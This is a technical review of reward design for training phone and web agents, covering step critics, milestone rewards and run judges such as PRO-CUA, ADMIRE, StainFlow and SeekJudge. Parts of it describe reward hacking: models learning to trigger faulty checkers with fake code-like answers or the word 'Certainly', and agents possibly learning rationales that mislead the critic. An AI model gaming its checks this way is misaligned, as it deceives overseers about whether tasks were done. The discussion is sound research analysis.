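D'Oro and colleagues show an extreme case on OSWorld, where each task always starts from the same state. They recorded a leading model's successful runs and replayed the clicks and keystrokes with a small script that took no input from the screen. The script completed 71.1% of tasks, slightly more than the model's 70.6%. AndroidWorld's changing details make exact replay much harder, but a critic can still learn which actions usually work there.

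The AndroidWorld data also complicates the comparison between step and outcome rewards. Both agents trained in AndroidWorld, but only the step-reward agent benefited from 26,000 human judgements made there, so some of its four-task lead may come from that extra information rather than from scoring each step. A fairer test would give the outcome-reward agent the same labels in another form, for example by training it to imitate the approved actions before reinforcement learning.

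AndroidWorld scores are also much higher now. Favreau and colleagues report that by 9 November 2026 the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, and single models trained for the whole task reached up to 80.2%. Chen and colleagues worked with an agent that failed about two thirds of the tasks. By Vasudev and colleagues' formula, the same critic would probably help a stronger agent less.

### How much the agent can do by ranking its own actions

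The AndroidControl tests compare single actions with recorded ones, so their results depend less on luck over a whole run. On the harder version, which gives only the overall instruction, UI-TARS chose the right type of action (such as a click or a scroll) 77.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning with GUI-Shepherd's verdicts raised this to 79.6%, while using the critic instead to choose among five proposals raised it to 81.7%.

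Most of the gain from selection doesn't require a critic. When Chen and colleagues had UI-TARS rank three of its own proposals by the probability it gave them, its accuracy on action type was 80.8%, compared with 81.1% when GUI-Shepherd ranked three. Self-ranking produced 3.4 of the 3.7 points gained, probably because it discards proposals the agent gave a low probability. For the complete action, including where to click and what to type, the figures were 64.8% and 65.2%. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the critic's improvement "substantially more significant". Choosing among more proposals helped only slightly, with 81.7% on action type for eight and 81.5% for sixteen.

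The same comparison is missing for AndroidWorld, so it's unclear how many of the six extra tasks are due to the critic. Chae and colleagues' results with Web-Shepherd are more convincing on this point, because a prompted critic that also chose among five actions added only one task.

Written reasoning made little difference. A critic trained on labels alone reached 80.9%, and one also trained on GPT-4o's rationales reached 81.1%. GPT-4o had seen the correct action when it wrote them, so they may not be the best test of reasoning, but 0.2 points is a small gain for the extra computation of generating a rationale at every judgement.

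Errors in the benchmark also make gaps this small hard to interpret. *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) found that about 30% of the benchmark had ambiguous instructions, wrong answers or several valid actions of which only one counted. These errors could hide some of GUI-Shepherd's advantage, since its annotators accepted useful actions that the benchmark marks as wrong because they differ from the recording.

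Chen and colleagues also compared GUI-Shepherd with a rule-based reward that checks only whether a proposed action matches the recorded one in type and in any text entered. On a validation set, training with the rule raised accuracy on action type from 77.5% to 79.6% in 200 updates, while training with GUI-Shepherd reached 79.3% after 375 updates. The researchers treat the rule as the upper limit of what perfect rewards could achieve, but it ignores where a click lands. A click on "Create account" would earn full reward even if the recorded action was a click on "Continue as guest". GUI-Shepherd does judge where a click lands, so training with it could have led to higher accuracy on complete actions, but it reached 63.9%, compared with 64.1% for the rule.

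## PRO-CUA: rewarding any useful action instead of the demonstrated one

Chen and colleagues compared their critic with a rule that rewards matching the recorded action, but only on recorded screens. In *PRO-CUA*, He and colleagues trained web agents with both kinds of reward and tested them on live websites, where an agent can also succeed by a route that wasn't recorded. Their critic approves any action that advances the task, even if no one has demonstrated it.

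### The cost of accepting one right answer

Most screens offer several good actions. To book a flight, an agent might tap "Search Flights", type a destination into the search bar or open "Explore Trips". For *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had 27 annotators identify the valid actions on 4,173 phone screens, who found an average of 2.95 per screen. Counting only the recorded action as correct lowered agents' scores by up to 16.09 percentage points.

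Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call this problem partial verifiability. An action that matches the recording is almost certainly valid, but one that doesn't match could be a mistake or another good route. They prove a lower bound on how often an agent completes its tasks, assuming that every failed run contains at least one invalid action:

success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − V)

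H is the maximum number of steps. M is the average probability that the agent picks the recorded action, and V is the average probability that it picks a different but valid one. C measures how much the screens the agent reaches differ from those in the recordings, and equals 1 if there is no difference.

Suppose H is 10, C is 1 and M is 0.6. If V is 0.38, the agent makes an invalid choice on 2% of steps and succeeds at least 80% of the time. If V is 0.3, it makes an invalid choice on 10% of steps, and the lower bound on its success rate falls to zero. Two agents with the same matching score can therefore differ greatly in reliability. Training on matches can also raise M by taking probability from other valid actions, which lowers V by the same amount and leaves the bound unchanged.

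*LiteGUI* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from accepting only one action per screen, using a small desktop agent that completed 11.56% of OSWorld tasks before reinforcement learning. GRPO with one accepted action per screen lowered this to 6.56%, while GRPO with a human-checked list of accepted actions raised it slightly, to 11.84%. Most of the gap between the two rewards therefore comes from the drop caused by the single-action reward. However, making such lists takes a lot of work, and they still omit some valid actions.

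### Four definitions of a correct step

A step could count as correct because it matches the demonstration, advances the task now, leaves success reachable, or lies on a shortest path to the goal. Suppose the kettle agent has just searched for "kettle". The results page shows a £32 kettle with an "Add to basket" button and a £45 kettle with a "Buy now" button that immediately charges the stored card. In the demonstration, the person set the price filter next.

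| Action | Matches the demonstration | Advances the task now | Leaves success reachable | Lies on a shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the price filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sort by price | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add the £32 kettle to the basket | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the delivery policy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Click "Buy now" on the £45 kettle | No | No | No | No |

The definitions agree only on the last action. The most lenient one requires only that success remain reachable. *AgentPRM* (2025) points out that an agent can undo many poor clicks with the Back button, so this definition mainly rejects actions that the agent can't reverse. The shortest-path definition is the strictest, and in this example it rejects even the demonstrated action. *SeekJudge* (2026) comes close to it by asking whether an ideal agent that knew the correct approach would have taken the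 step.

"Advances the task" is harder to define. *CUARewardBench* (2025) counts a step as correct if it raises the probability that the run will succeed. A redundant step leaves that probability unchanged, but annotators found such steps hard to identify reliably, so the benchmark mostly leaves them out. The probability also depends on the agent. Setting the price filter helps an agent that might otherwise pick the £45 kettle, but does little for one that reads prices carefully.

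He and colleagues say their critic checks whether an action advances the task, but their instructions are stricter. They tell the critic to check whether the action is the "strictly correct and necessary step" and to reject it if an alternative would lead to a strictly better outcome. A critic that applied this literally could reject the price filter, since adding the £32 kettle advances the task further in one click.

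### Grading actions without executing them

PRO-CUA repeats two stages ten times. In the first, the current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, taking up to 20 steps on each. The system saves every screen along with the steps that led to it. It keeps only runs in which the agent finished and gave an answer, even a wrong one. This removes many runs in which the agent got stuck on one page.

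In the second stage, the agent proposes several new actions for each saved screen. The critic marks each one correct or incorrect, and GRPO compares the marks for the same screen. The agent never executes these proposals, so the critic could grade eight versions of "Place order" without triggering a purchase. Slow web pages also don't delay training.

An action's advantage depends only on the marks for that screen, so extra approved steps can't raise the total the way they can when training sums step rewards over a run. But later events don't count either, so an action earns the same reward whether the run ends in success or failure.

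The critic has to predict what an action will do without seeing the screen it would lead to. It receives the instruction, the earlier actions, the proposed action with the agent's reasoning, and the current screenshot with a red mark on the target. The mark at least makes the target clear. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bel* that a model choosing among an agent's proposals did significantly worse when it received a tap's coordinates as text than when it saw the tap drawn on the screen.

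### The same screens with different rewards

To compare the critic with reference matching, He and colleagues took a reference action for each screen from the agent's own successful runs, not from a human expert. If the agent bought the kettle after a detour to the delivery policy, reference matching would reward the detour and reject setting the price filter.

The rule checks the type of action, the target and any text, and an action that differs on any one of them gets no credit for correctness. For example, typing straight into the search box fails if the reference action was to click on it first. A match isn't fully reliable either, because text needs only a certain overlap in words, so "kettle under 60" would pass as a match for "kettle under 40".

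He and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter agent, Qwen3-VL-4B, with three different rewards on the same set of screens, all from successful runs. They tested each version on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

| Reward for each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.5% |
| Match with the reference action | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as critic | 36.6% |
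| GPT-5-mini as critic | 36.8% |

Any of the three rewards gave most of the improvement. The critics scored about two points higher than the rule, but this could be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about three points with a few hundred tasks. The critic did at least about as well as the rule without needing reference actions.

The smaller critic's result is more surprising because the agent learned from a critic of its own size and family. That result may not carry over to other kinds of work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect reward checks, describes a programming experiment in which training with a 4-billion-parameter checker levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, while training with a 30-billion-parameter checker reached 0.871.

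### Learning from failed runs

The full version of PRO-CUA also trains on screens from failed runs, which reference matching can't use because they have no verified correct action. He and colleagues tested it on three web benchmarks against two other methods that also learn from the agent's own runs. One imitates the successful runs, and the other uses the matching rule.

| Agent | Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
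|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Imitation | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Matching rule | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Imitation | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Matching rule | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PRO-CUA | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

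On WebVoyager, the smaller agent scored 7.7 points higher with PRO-CUA than with the matching rule. When both methods used the same screens, the lead was only about two points, so the rest probably comes from the screens that PRO-CUA adds. Those screens also give the agent more training examples in each round. A fairer test would limit both methods to the same number of examples, to show whether failed runs are especially useful or whether more data of any kind would help.

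PRO-CUA's advantage is less certain on benchmarks other than WebVoyager, where it gained most and from which He and colleagues derived their training tasks. The Mind2Web-Live percentages are consistent with a set of 72 tasks. If that is the size, PRO-CUA beat the rule by five tasks with the smaller agent and four with the larger. On Online-Mind2Web, the smaller agent did slightly better with the rule than with PRO-CUA.

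GPT-5 judged whether each run had succeeded from the agent's actions and screenshots, so it could accept a purchase that only looked complete or miss an account that the shop had opened without showing it on screen. He et al. also excluded sites that blocked automated agents or didn't work, including 28 from the Mind2Web tasks.

None of PRO-CUA's comparisons uses reinforcement learning with an outcome reward for the whole run, so the results don't show how much step rewards add to that kind of training. The imitation method and the matching rule use outcomes only to select successful runs.

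### Why a lenient critic can still teach

GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions during training, while Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%. The resulting agents were almost equally successful. He and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini may have rejected valid actions that it would not have chosen itself. It may also have followed the strict instructions more closely, or caught more real mistakes. They did not compare the two critics' judgments with human labels, so the cause is unclear.

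He and colleagues take the similar results as evidence that training tolerates critic errors better than best-of-n selection does. In selection, one wrong preference can decide what the agent does, whereas training combines judgements from many screens. The critics' different approval rates show that one was stricter, but not how often either was wrong.

GRPO does remove differences in strictness if they affect all actions equally. Let T be the share of good actions that a critic approves, and F the share of bad ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that, if the errors are random,

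average advantage of good actions − average advantage of bad actions = (T − F) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Subtracting the group's average removes any approval that good and bad actions receive equally. The following example uses two invented critics on a screen where half of the agent's proposals are good.

| Critic | T | F | Average reward | Difference in advantage | Highest accuracy in selection |
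|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 68% |

The critics' average rewards are close to those that He and colleagues observed, and the two training signals are almost equally strong. A critic can still be too lenient, because the agent learns nothing from a group of actions if the critic approves all of them.

The last column uses a formula from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026). If the agent executes a random action from those the critic approves, its accuracy can't exceed the share of approved actions that are good, however many it proposes. In training, Rad and colleagues' model predicts that random errors only slow the agent's learning, as long as T is greater than F. This is the best theoretical support for He and colleagues' claim. But Gupta and Joshi found that random errors can also lower final accuracy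 when training is short or includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. PRO-CUA ran for ten rounds, and its training objective includes such a penalty.

Selection can be more tolerant too. Graded scores, which GUI-Shepherd used, already remove the effect of uniform leniency. Fan and colleagues also replace the agent's first choice only if it scores below a threshold and another action beats it by a set margin. With this rule, using an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B model as the critic raised an agent's single-step accuracy from 60.7% to 62.8%.

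He and colleagues did not use their own critics for selection, so they have no direct comparison. Chen and colleagues tried one critic both ways and got mixed results.

### Errors that training reinforces

Comparing actions within a group doesn't remove the critic's bias towards a particular kind of wrong action. Suppose an agent at the checkout proposes "Create account" four times and "Continue as guest" four times. The critic approves every "Create account" because it looks like progress, but approves only two of the four "Continue as guest" actions. The average reward is 0.75, so "Create account" gets an advantage of +0.58 each time, while "Continue as guest" averages −0.58. Training then makes the agent more likely to create an account. More samples don't help, because the critic makes the same mistake in every group.

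In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors by training models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors mainly delayed learning. But when a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code-like text with a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker accepted answers containing "Certainly", the model put the word before mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's overall error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, because the model could learn to trigger an error that was rare at first.

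A web agent could learn to give reasons for its actions that mislead the critic. PRO-CUA's critic reads those reasons, and both WebArbiter and GUI-Critic-R1 have approved wrong clicks because the stated intention was right. If PRO-CUA's critic has the same weakness, training could reinforce convincing explanations for clicks that miss their target. A critic used only to choose among proposed actions would make the same mistakes, but the agent would not learn to cause more of them. PRO-CUA's agents improved over ten rounds, so any such errors did not outweigh what they learned. With more rounds, a developer would need to keep checking task completion as well as the critic's average reward, because that reward would rise whether the agent was improving or learning to mislead the critic.

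## ADMIRE and StainFlow: finding milestones in completed runs

PRO-CUA's critic has to predict what an action will do. During training, it is also possible to let the agent finish and then look back for the steps that made progress. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called ADMIRE, which takes its milestones from successful runs. StainFlow, by Hao and colleagues, instead follows the things a task mentions, such as a file or a phone number, from screen to screen.

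ADMIRE and StainFlow both address a weakness of milestones fixed in advance, which is that an agent can complete a task without reaching all of them. Suppose a user asks a phone agent to find the number in Priya's latest message and save it to Priya's contact. A developer might list four milestones: open the message, open the contact for editing, type the number, and save. But many phones let the agent tap the number, choose "Add to contact" and pick Priya, and the phone fills in the number. An agent that does this never types the number, so it misses the third milestone. If the milestones must come in order, it gets no credit for saving either. Checklists written before the run, like Web-Shepherd's, have the same problem whenever an item describes one way of doing something.

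### How ADMIRE writes and matches milestones

ADMIRE starts with no milestones. When the agent first succeeds at a task, GPT-4o receives the actions and screenshots from that run and lists only the essential steps, with placeholders for details such as names and dates. After later successes, GPT-4o compares a new run with the list and is instructed to keep the list unless the new run clearly shows a shorter or more precise way to do the task. ADMIRE updates the list before scoring, so a newly discovered shortcut can earn credit immediately.

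To score a run, ADMIRE compares the agent's description of each action with the next milestone on the list. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, converts both sentences into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the vectors measures how close their meanings are:

match score of a step = similarity to the next milestone, if above 0.75; otherwise 0

After a match, ADMIRE moves on to the following milestone. It never skips one.

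Human experts rated the finished lists 4.42 out of 5 on average, so the milestones are mostly sound. Matching them to actions is less reliable. Sentence-BERT was right on 81.3% of 500 hand-labelled pairs, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. Zheng and colleagues accept the lower accuracy because Sentence-BERT took 11 seconds and GPT-4o took 780.

The milestones are described as verifiable, but they are matched only against the agent's description, not the screen. The milestone "Enter the number" would match even if the agent typed the wrong number, and the mistake would go undetected until the final check.

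### Different rules for successful and failed runs

A successful run often includes detours, so ADMIRE credits only the steps that match a milestone. In a failed run, it also gives every step a base reward for the progress made:

milestone reward in a successful run = match score

milestone reward in a failed run = k ÷ K + 0.5 × match score

K is the number of milestones on the list and k is the number reached. The table below applies both rules to two attempts at the phone task. The attempts share their first four steps, and every match scores 0.8.

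| Step | Successful run | Reward | Failed run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open Messages | 0 | Open Messages | 0 |
| 2 | Open Priya's message | 0.80 | Open Priya's message | 0.65 |
| 3 | Open Contacts | 0 | Open Contacts | 0.25 |
| 4 | Open Priya's contact for editing | 0.80 | Open Priya's contact for editing | 0.90 |
| 5 | Type the number | 0.80 | Close the contact | 0.50 |
| 6 | Save | 0.80 | Reopen the contact | 0.50 |

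ADMIRE then adds the benchmark's own verdict on the run:

total reward of a step = outcome + 0.5 × format + 0.3 × 0.99ᴱ × milestone reward

The outcome is 1 or 0, the format score is −1 for an action the software can't read and 0 otherwise, and E is the number of training rounds so far. A failed step can receive at most 0.45, while every readable step in a successful run receives at least 1.

Zheng and colleagues use a version of GRPO that compares each step with all the steps in the group, not only with those at the same position. This matters most when every run in a group has the same outcome. If all of them failed like the run in the table, closing the contact would get an advantage of +0.12, because it comes after two milestones, while opening Messages would get −1.64. The table follows the paper's algorithm, which counts the milestones reached so far. The paper's text instead defines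 k over the whole run, which would treat the two actions alike.

In the experiments, removing the base reward from failed runs lowered performance more than any other change. Adding it to successful runs also lowered performance, which supports using separate rules for failed and successful runs.

### Following a phone number with StainFlow

StainFlow uses a list of two to ten entities that should appear on screen, rather than a list of steps. A helper model, Qwen3.5 with 9 or 27 billion parameters, generates this list from the instruction. For the phone task, the entities could be the number and Priya's contact. The number is unknown at first, so the model leaves its value blank and fills it in when the number appears.

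The helper model then looks for each entity on every screen and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. StainFlow turns this into a "stain", a term borrowed from methods for tracing network traffic:

stain = the model's confidence, if the entity is visible; otherwise γ × the previous stain

Here γ is 0.5 for entities such as a number or a message, and 0.8 for lasting context such as an app or folder. Both values are below 1, so the stain fades after the entity leaves the screen.

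A step becomes a candidate for credit if any stain reaches 0.9 or changes. For each candidate, StainFlow collects the screens just before and after it, plus any others anywhere in the run where the same entity's stain was high or changing. The helper model examines these screens and accepts the candidate as a key step only if the step establishes something new that matters to the task. The accepted steps mark the stages of the run.

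This linking helps when the agent saves the contact. The final screen shows a number, but whether it is correct depends on a message the agent read several steps earlier. The number's stain leads back to that message, so the model can compare the two.

The score for each step combines the average stain, weighted by each entity's importance, with the verdict on the step:

step score = 0.4 × average stain + 0.6 × (1 for a key step, 0 otherwise)

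In this example, the two entities have equal weight, and the helper model's confidence is 0.9 whenever it sees one.

| Screen | Stain of number | Stain of contact | Key step? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List of messages | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2. Priya's message, with the number | 0.90 | 0 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 3. Contacts, before Priya is in view | 0.45 | 0 | No | 0.09 |
| 4. Priya's contact, open for editing | 0.23 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.83 |
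| 5. Number typed but not saved | 0.90 | 0.90 | No | 0.36 |
| 6. Contact saved | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.96 |

An agent that used "Add to contact" would also find the number, reach the contact and save it, so it could earn similar credit without typing.

Hao and colleagues' published formulas assign each screen's score to the action the agent takes there, not to the action that led there. The agent would therefore earn the 0.78 for leaving Priya's message and nothing for opening it. Their code may shift the scores by one step, but they don't mention this in the paper.

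The stains also do less to divide a run into stages than the paper suggests. Any change in a stain, including fading, makes a step a candidate, so nearly every step qualifies once an entity has appeared. The helper model therefore does most of the selecting. Hao and colleagues report that the linked evidence usually spans more than ten steps on phones and desktops, and conclude that important evidence is often far away. But a rule this inclusive would produce long spans even if the important evidence were nearby. Their better evidence is a test with the smaller helper model, where replacing the linked screens with only the adjacent ones lowered the agent's success rate from 60.3% to 57.8%, a difference of three tasks.

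For training, StainFlow compares the step scores with those of all the steps in the group and adds the result to the usual outcome advantage:

advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.5 × (step score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

### Results on AndroidWorld

Both teams trained and tested agents on AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks. For training, Hao and colleagues kept the same types of task but changed the names, dates and other details.

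| Agent | No reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | With ADMIRE | With StainFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18.1% | 26.7% | 31.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8% | 39.7% | 44.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.3% | 54.3% | 57.8% | 62.3% |

The first two rows come from Zheng and colleagues. Their abstract reports a gain of over 10 percentage points, which is relative to the untrained models. Compared with outcome rewards, ADMIRE added 4.3 points, or five tasks, with each model. They mark the results as statistically significant, but 4.3 points is less than one standard error if each figure comes from a single pass through the benchmark. They chose the milestone weight of 0.3 after seeing that it worked best on AndroidWorld, which may slightly inflate the result.

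ADMIRE should help most on long tasks, but the evidence for this is thin. The 7-billion-parameter agent completed 19.0% of hard tasks with ADMIRE and 9.5% with outcome rewards, which is probably four and two tasks out of 21. The breakdown by difficulty is also hard to reconcile with the main result. It implies that the outcome-reward agent completed 42 tasks in total, but the overall success rate of 39.7% on 116 tasks implies 46.

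In the last row, StainFlow leads outcome rewards by 8 points, or about nine tasks, which is roughly 1.2 standard errors. With the smaller helper model, it leads by seven tasks. The comparison with ADMIRE isn't fair because Hao and colleagues simplified ADMIRE's rewards to 1 for a step that reaches a milestone and 0 for any other. This removes the base reward for failed runs, and in Zheng and colleagues' tests, removing that part hurt results the most. Even so, the simplified version beat outcome rewards by four tasks, so two teams have found a small advantage for ADMIRE's milestones.

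Zheng and colleagues also tried ADMIRE on WebShop, a simulated shop that agents navigate through text. With GRPO, ADMIRE raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent from 50.0% to 57.0%. The choice of training algorithm made a bigger difference, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 71.9% with outcome rewards alone and 78.1% with ADMIRE.

### Whether the agents learn faster

Neither team reports success rates partway through training, so it's unclear whether milestones speed up learning or only improve the final agent. Hao and colleagues plot the average step score over 70 training steps. StainFlow's rises from about 0.5 to 0.65, while ADMIRE's fluctuates and stays mostly below 0.3. But each method is plotted using its own scores, so one that credits more steps will have a higher curve even if its agent learns no faster.

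A training round took an average of 167 seconds with outcome rewards, 188 with ADMIRE, and 388 when GPT-4o judged every step. ADMIRE would therefore save time compared with outcome rewards if it reduced the number of rounds by more than about 11%.

### Before the first success

ADMIRE can't help with a task until the agent has completed it once. If all eight attempts fail and the task has no milestone list yet, the agent learns no more than it would from outcome rewards.

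After that first success, however, failed attempts become useful. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt. A group of eight attempts will contain a success only about 34% of the time, so the agent learns nothing from outcome rewards in the other 66% of groups. Once ADMIRE has a list of milestones, the agent can learn from any group in which some runs get further than others.

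By round 100, 83.8% of the training tasks had milestones, and by the end 92.7% did. The remaining 7.3% were presumably among the hardest, and the agent got no guidance on them.

A developer could supply the first list of milestones from elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter agent with fixed milestones from the larger agent's training, and it completed 32 tasks, one more than with outcome rewards. It completed 33 with milestones written by people and 36 with ADMIRE's own.

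StainFlow avoids the problem because it gets its entities from the instruction. It can give steps different scores even when every run in a group failed. But then the helper model's judgement is the only signal, and the outcome can't correct its mistakes.

A program can detect milestones from the start when software reports its own state in a usable form. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in several text-based environments. In simulated household tasks, 39–47% of runs reached at least one milestone but still failed, so they received no outcome reward. On WebShop, crediting milestones raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 56.8% to 75.6%. The gain is larger than ADMIRE's, but the program has to recognise which pages bring the agent closer to the right product, and most real apps don't offer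 such a signal.

### When one route becomes the standard

ADMIRE learns milestones from a successful run but still keeps a single ordered list for each task, so multiple routes remain a problem. Suppose one run types Priya's number, another uses "Add to contact", and GPT-4o keeps the original list. The second run can match the first two milestones, but matching then stops at "type the number".

If these two runs make up the whole group, each step that matches a milestone gets an advantage of about +0.91 and every other step gets −1.10. Pressing "Save" is reinforced in the first run and discouraged in the second, although it completes the task in both. Reducing the milestone weight over time doesn't help here, because when every run succeeds, milestones are the only source of differences in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation restores those differences to full size. If half the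 runs fail, the outcome reward keeps the advantage positive for every step of the shortcut.

Updating the list could move credit to the shortcut, but the longer route would then lose some of its credit. Zheng and colleagues still found that updating helped on one task, deleting a note. The agent mostly matched the first two of four milestones with a fixed list, but kept matching all four with updates. Across AndroidWorld, agents built on either model completed three more tasks with updated milestones than with fixed human-written ones. On a second benchmark of small web tasks, the larger model did better with the human-written list, at 63.0% against 61.1%.

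*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) can keep several routes by combining all the runs in a group into a map of the states they visited. A state scores higher if runs that pass through it succeed more often than average, and if many of the successful runs pass through it. States on a less common route can still earn credit, but less of it. The method depends on recognising when two runs have reached the same state, which is easier in the text environments used to test it than on a phone.

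Milestones are also a poor test of whether a run succeeded. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to choose milestones from a finished run, a second to check them, and a third to decide whether the agent completed the task. When the third model was removed and every milestone had to pass, the system recognised only 5% of successful runs, down from 82.3%. Some of the failed checks may have been errors, but agents often succeed even when a step goes wrong.

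### Training without the benchmark's success check

ADMIRE and StainFlow both add their scores to AndroidWorld's own check of the final state, so their results don't show whether either method could train an agent in an app without such a check. Zheng and colleagues leave the use of milestones in place of this check to future work.

Li and colleagues train agents on their system's verdicts, which give one outcome reward per run and no step rewards. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 47.6% to 54.7% on AndroidWorld. Hao and colleagues got about the same gain from the benchmark's own check, but they used a different set of training tasks.

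*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of the finished task instead. It takes the last screen of a successful run, and a model marks the elements that show the task is complete, such as Priya's name and the saved number. During training, another model compares the agent's current screen with this example and reads the agent's action history. For some tasks that no model could complete, people provided the final screen by doing the task by hand, which also deals with the lack of early successes.

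On more than 300 recorded runs, this method judged success correctly over 90% of the time. An agent that started at 26.7% on AndroidWorld reached 30.2% with this method, three tasks short of the 32.8% it reached with the benchmark's own check. The example shows only where the run should end, so the agent can choose its own route. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a task can have more than one valid ending, and they keep only one. They also found deletions hard to mark, because the evidence of success is that something is no longer on the screen.

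## SeekJudge: averaging step scores over a run or assigning them to each action

Like OS-Themis, SeekJudge can replace a benchmark's success check with a model's verdict on the whole run, but it also labels every step. In *SeekJudge*, published in July 2026, Wan, Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of using these labels in reinforcement learning. The default averages the step scores into one reward for the run. A variant also gives each action its own score, which should make it easier to credit the right steps, but it did not consistently produce better agents.

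### Reading a run through notes

SeekJudge uses one model with 9 billion parameters in four roles:

- **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
- **Ground** looks up which button or field the agent's click coordinates actually hit, which should catch some clicks that miss their stated target.
- **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline. If it needs more evidence, it picks a screenshot and writes a question about it, for up to eight rounds. It then scores the run and labels the steps.
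- **Analyze** answers each question from that one screenshot, without seeing the rest of the run.

The simpler alternative is to give a judge many screenshots at once. Wan and colleagues tested how this affects CUAJudge, an existing judge, running on Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 123 recorded runs in which one screenshot was enough to determine the result. They always included that screenshot and added either others from the same run or noise images that took up as much of the model's input.

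As Wan and colleagues gave the judge more real screenshots, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68 to 61. Recall rose slightly, but precision fell from 56% to 45%, so more than half of the runs it accepted had failed. Noise images did not lower the F1 score, so the drop came from the content of the extra screenshots, not the length of the input. The researchers think the judge treats plausible-looking details as evidence of success. In training, a judge with this weakness would reward failed runs.

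More screenshots can still help a judge that might otherwise miss the important one. On 18 long runs averaging 272 steps, CUAJudge's F1 score rose from 65 to 72 when its limit went from 16 screenshots to 96. SeekJudge scored 77 with the same underlying model.

The follow-up questions are less clearly useful. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model judged runs slightly better without them, while a pair of larger models did slightly better with them. Wan and colleagues attribute the smaller model's result to its poor questions. They trained their own model to imitate larger ones in all four roles. Training used 45,416 examples and took about 41 hours on eight GPUs, according to ZJUSCL's model card, *SeekJudge 9B*.

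### Nine labels for a step

SeekJudge rates each run from 0 to 100 on seven scales, including how much of the task the agent completed and how many steps it wasted. A small statistical model converts the ratings into a run score. For training, the score leaves out two ratings that describe the task itself, such as whether the task is possible, because they are the same for every run in a GRPO group.

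Each step gets one of nine labels, and each label has a fixed score.

| Label | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes part of the task | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option when its text alone doesn't identify it | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier mistake | +0.05 |
| Neutral | Any other step on a correct route | 0 |
| Off path | Takes a detour or follows a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
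| Missed correction | Continues past a clear sign of a problem | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action whose result is already known | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | Makes a mistake that a later step relies on or that spoils the result | −0.15 |
| False claim | Declares an unfinished task complete, with no earlier wrong action to blame | −0.15 |

SeekJudge can use definitions like "wrong action" only because, unlike PRO-CUA's critic, it labels steps after the run.

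### The two rewards

In the default design, the run score and the average step score make up one reward:

reward of a run = run score + 2 × average step score

Wan and colleagues set the weight to 2 before training and tried no other value. GRPO then compares the run rewards within the group as usual, so every step in a run still gets the same advantage.

The variant adds each step's own score to the reward of its run:

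reward of a step = reward of the run + 2 × score of the step

advantage of a step = (reward of the step − mean over all steps in the group) ÷ standard deviation over all those steps

A step's score therefore counts both in the average for its run and in the reward for its own action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete slide 3 of an open presentation. Run A succeeds after a small detour, and its run score is 0.90. Run B deletes slide 3, then presses Delete again and loses another slide, so its run score is 0.30. Their average step scores are 0.025 and 0, which makes the run rewards 0.95 and 0.30. If these two runs form the whole group, the advantages are as follows.

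| Run and action | Label | Step score | Advantage, default | Advantage, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Scroll to the last slide | Off path | −0.05 | +1.00 | +0.51 |
| A2. Select slide 3 | Neutral | 0 | +1.00 | +0.76 |
| A3. Press Delete | Milestone | +0.15 | +1.00 | +1.52 |
| A4. Report completion | Neutral | 0 | +1.00 | +0.76 |
| B1. Select slide 3 | Neutral | 0 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
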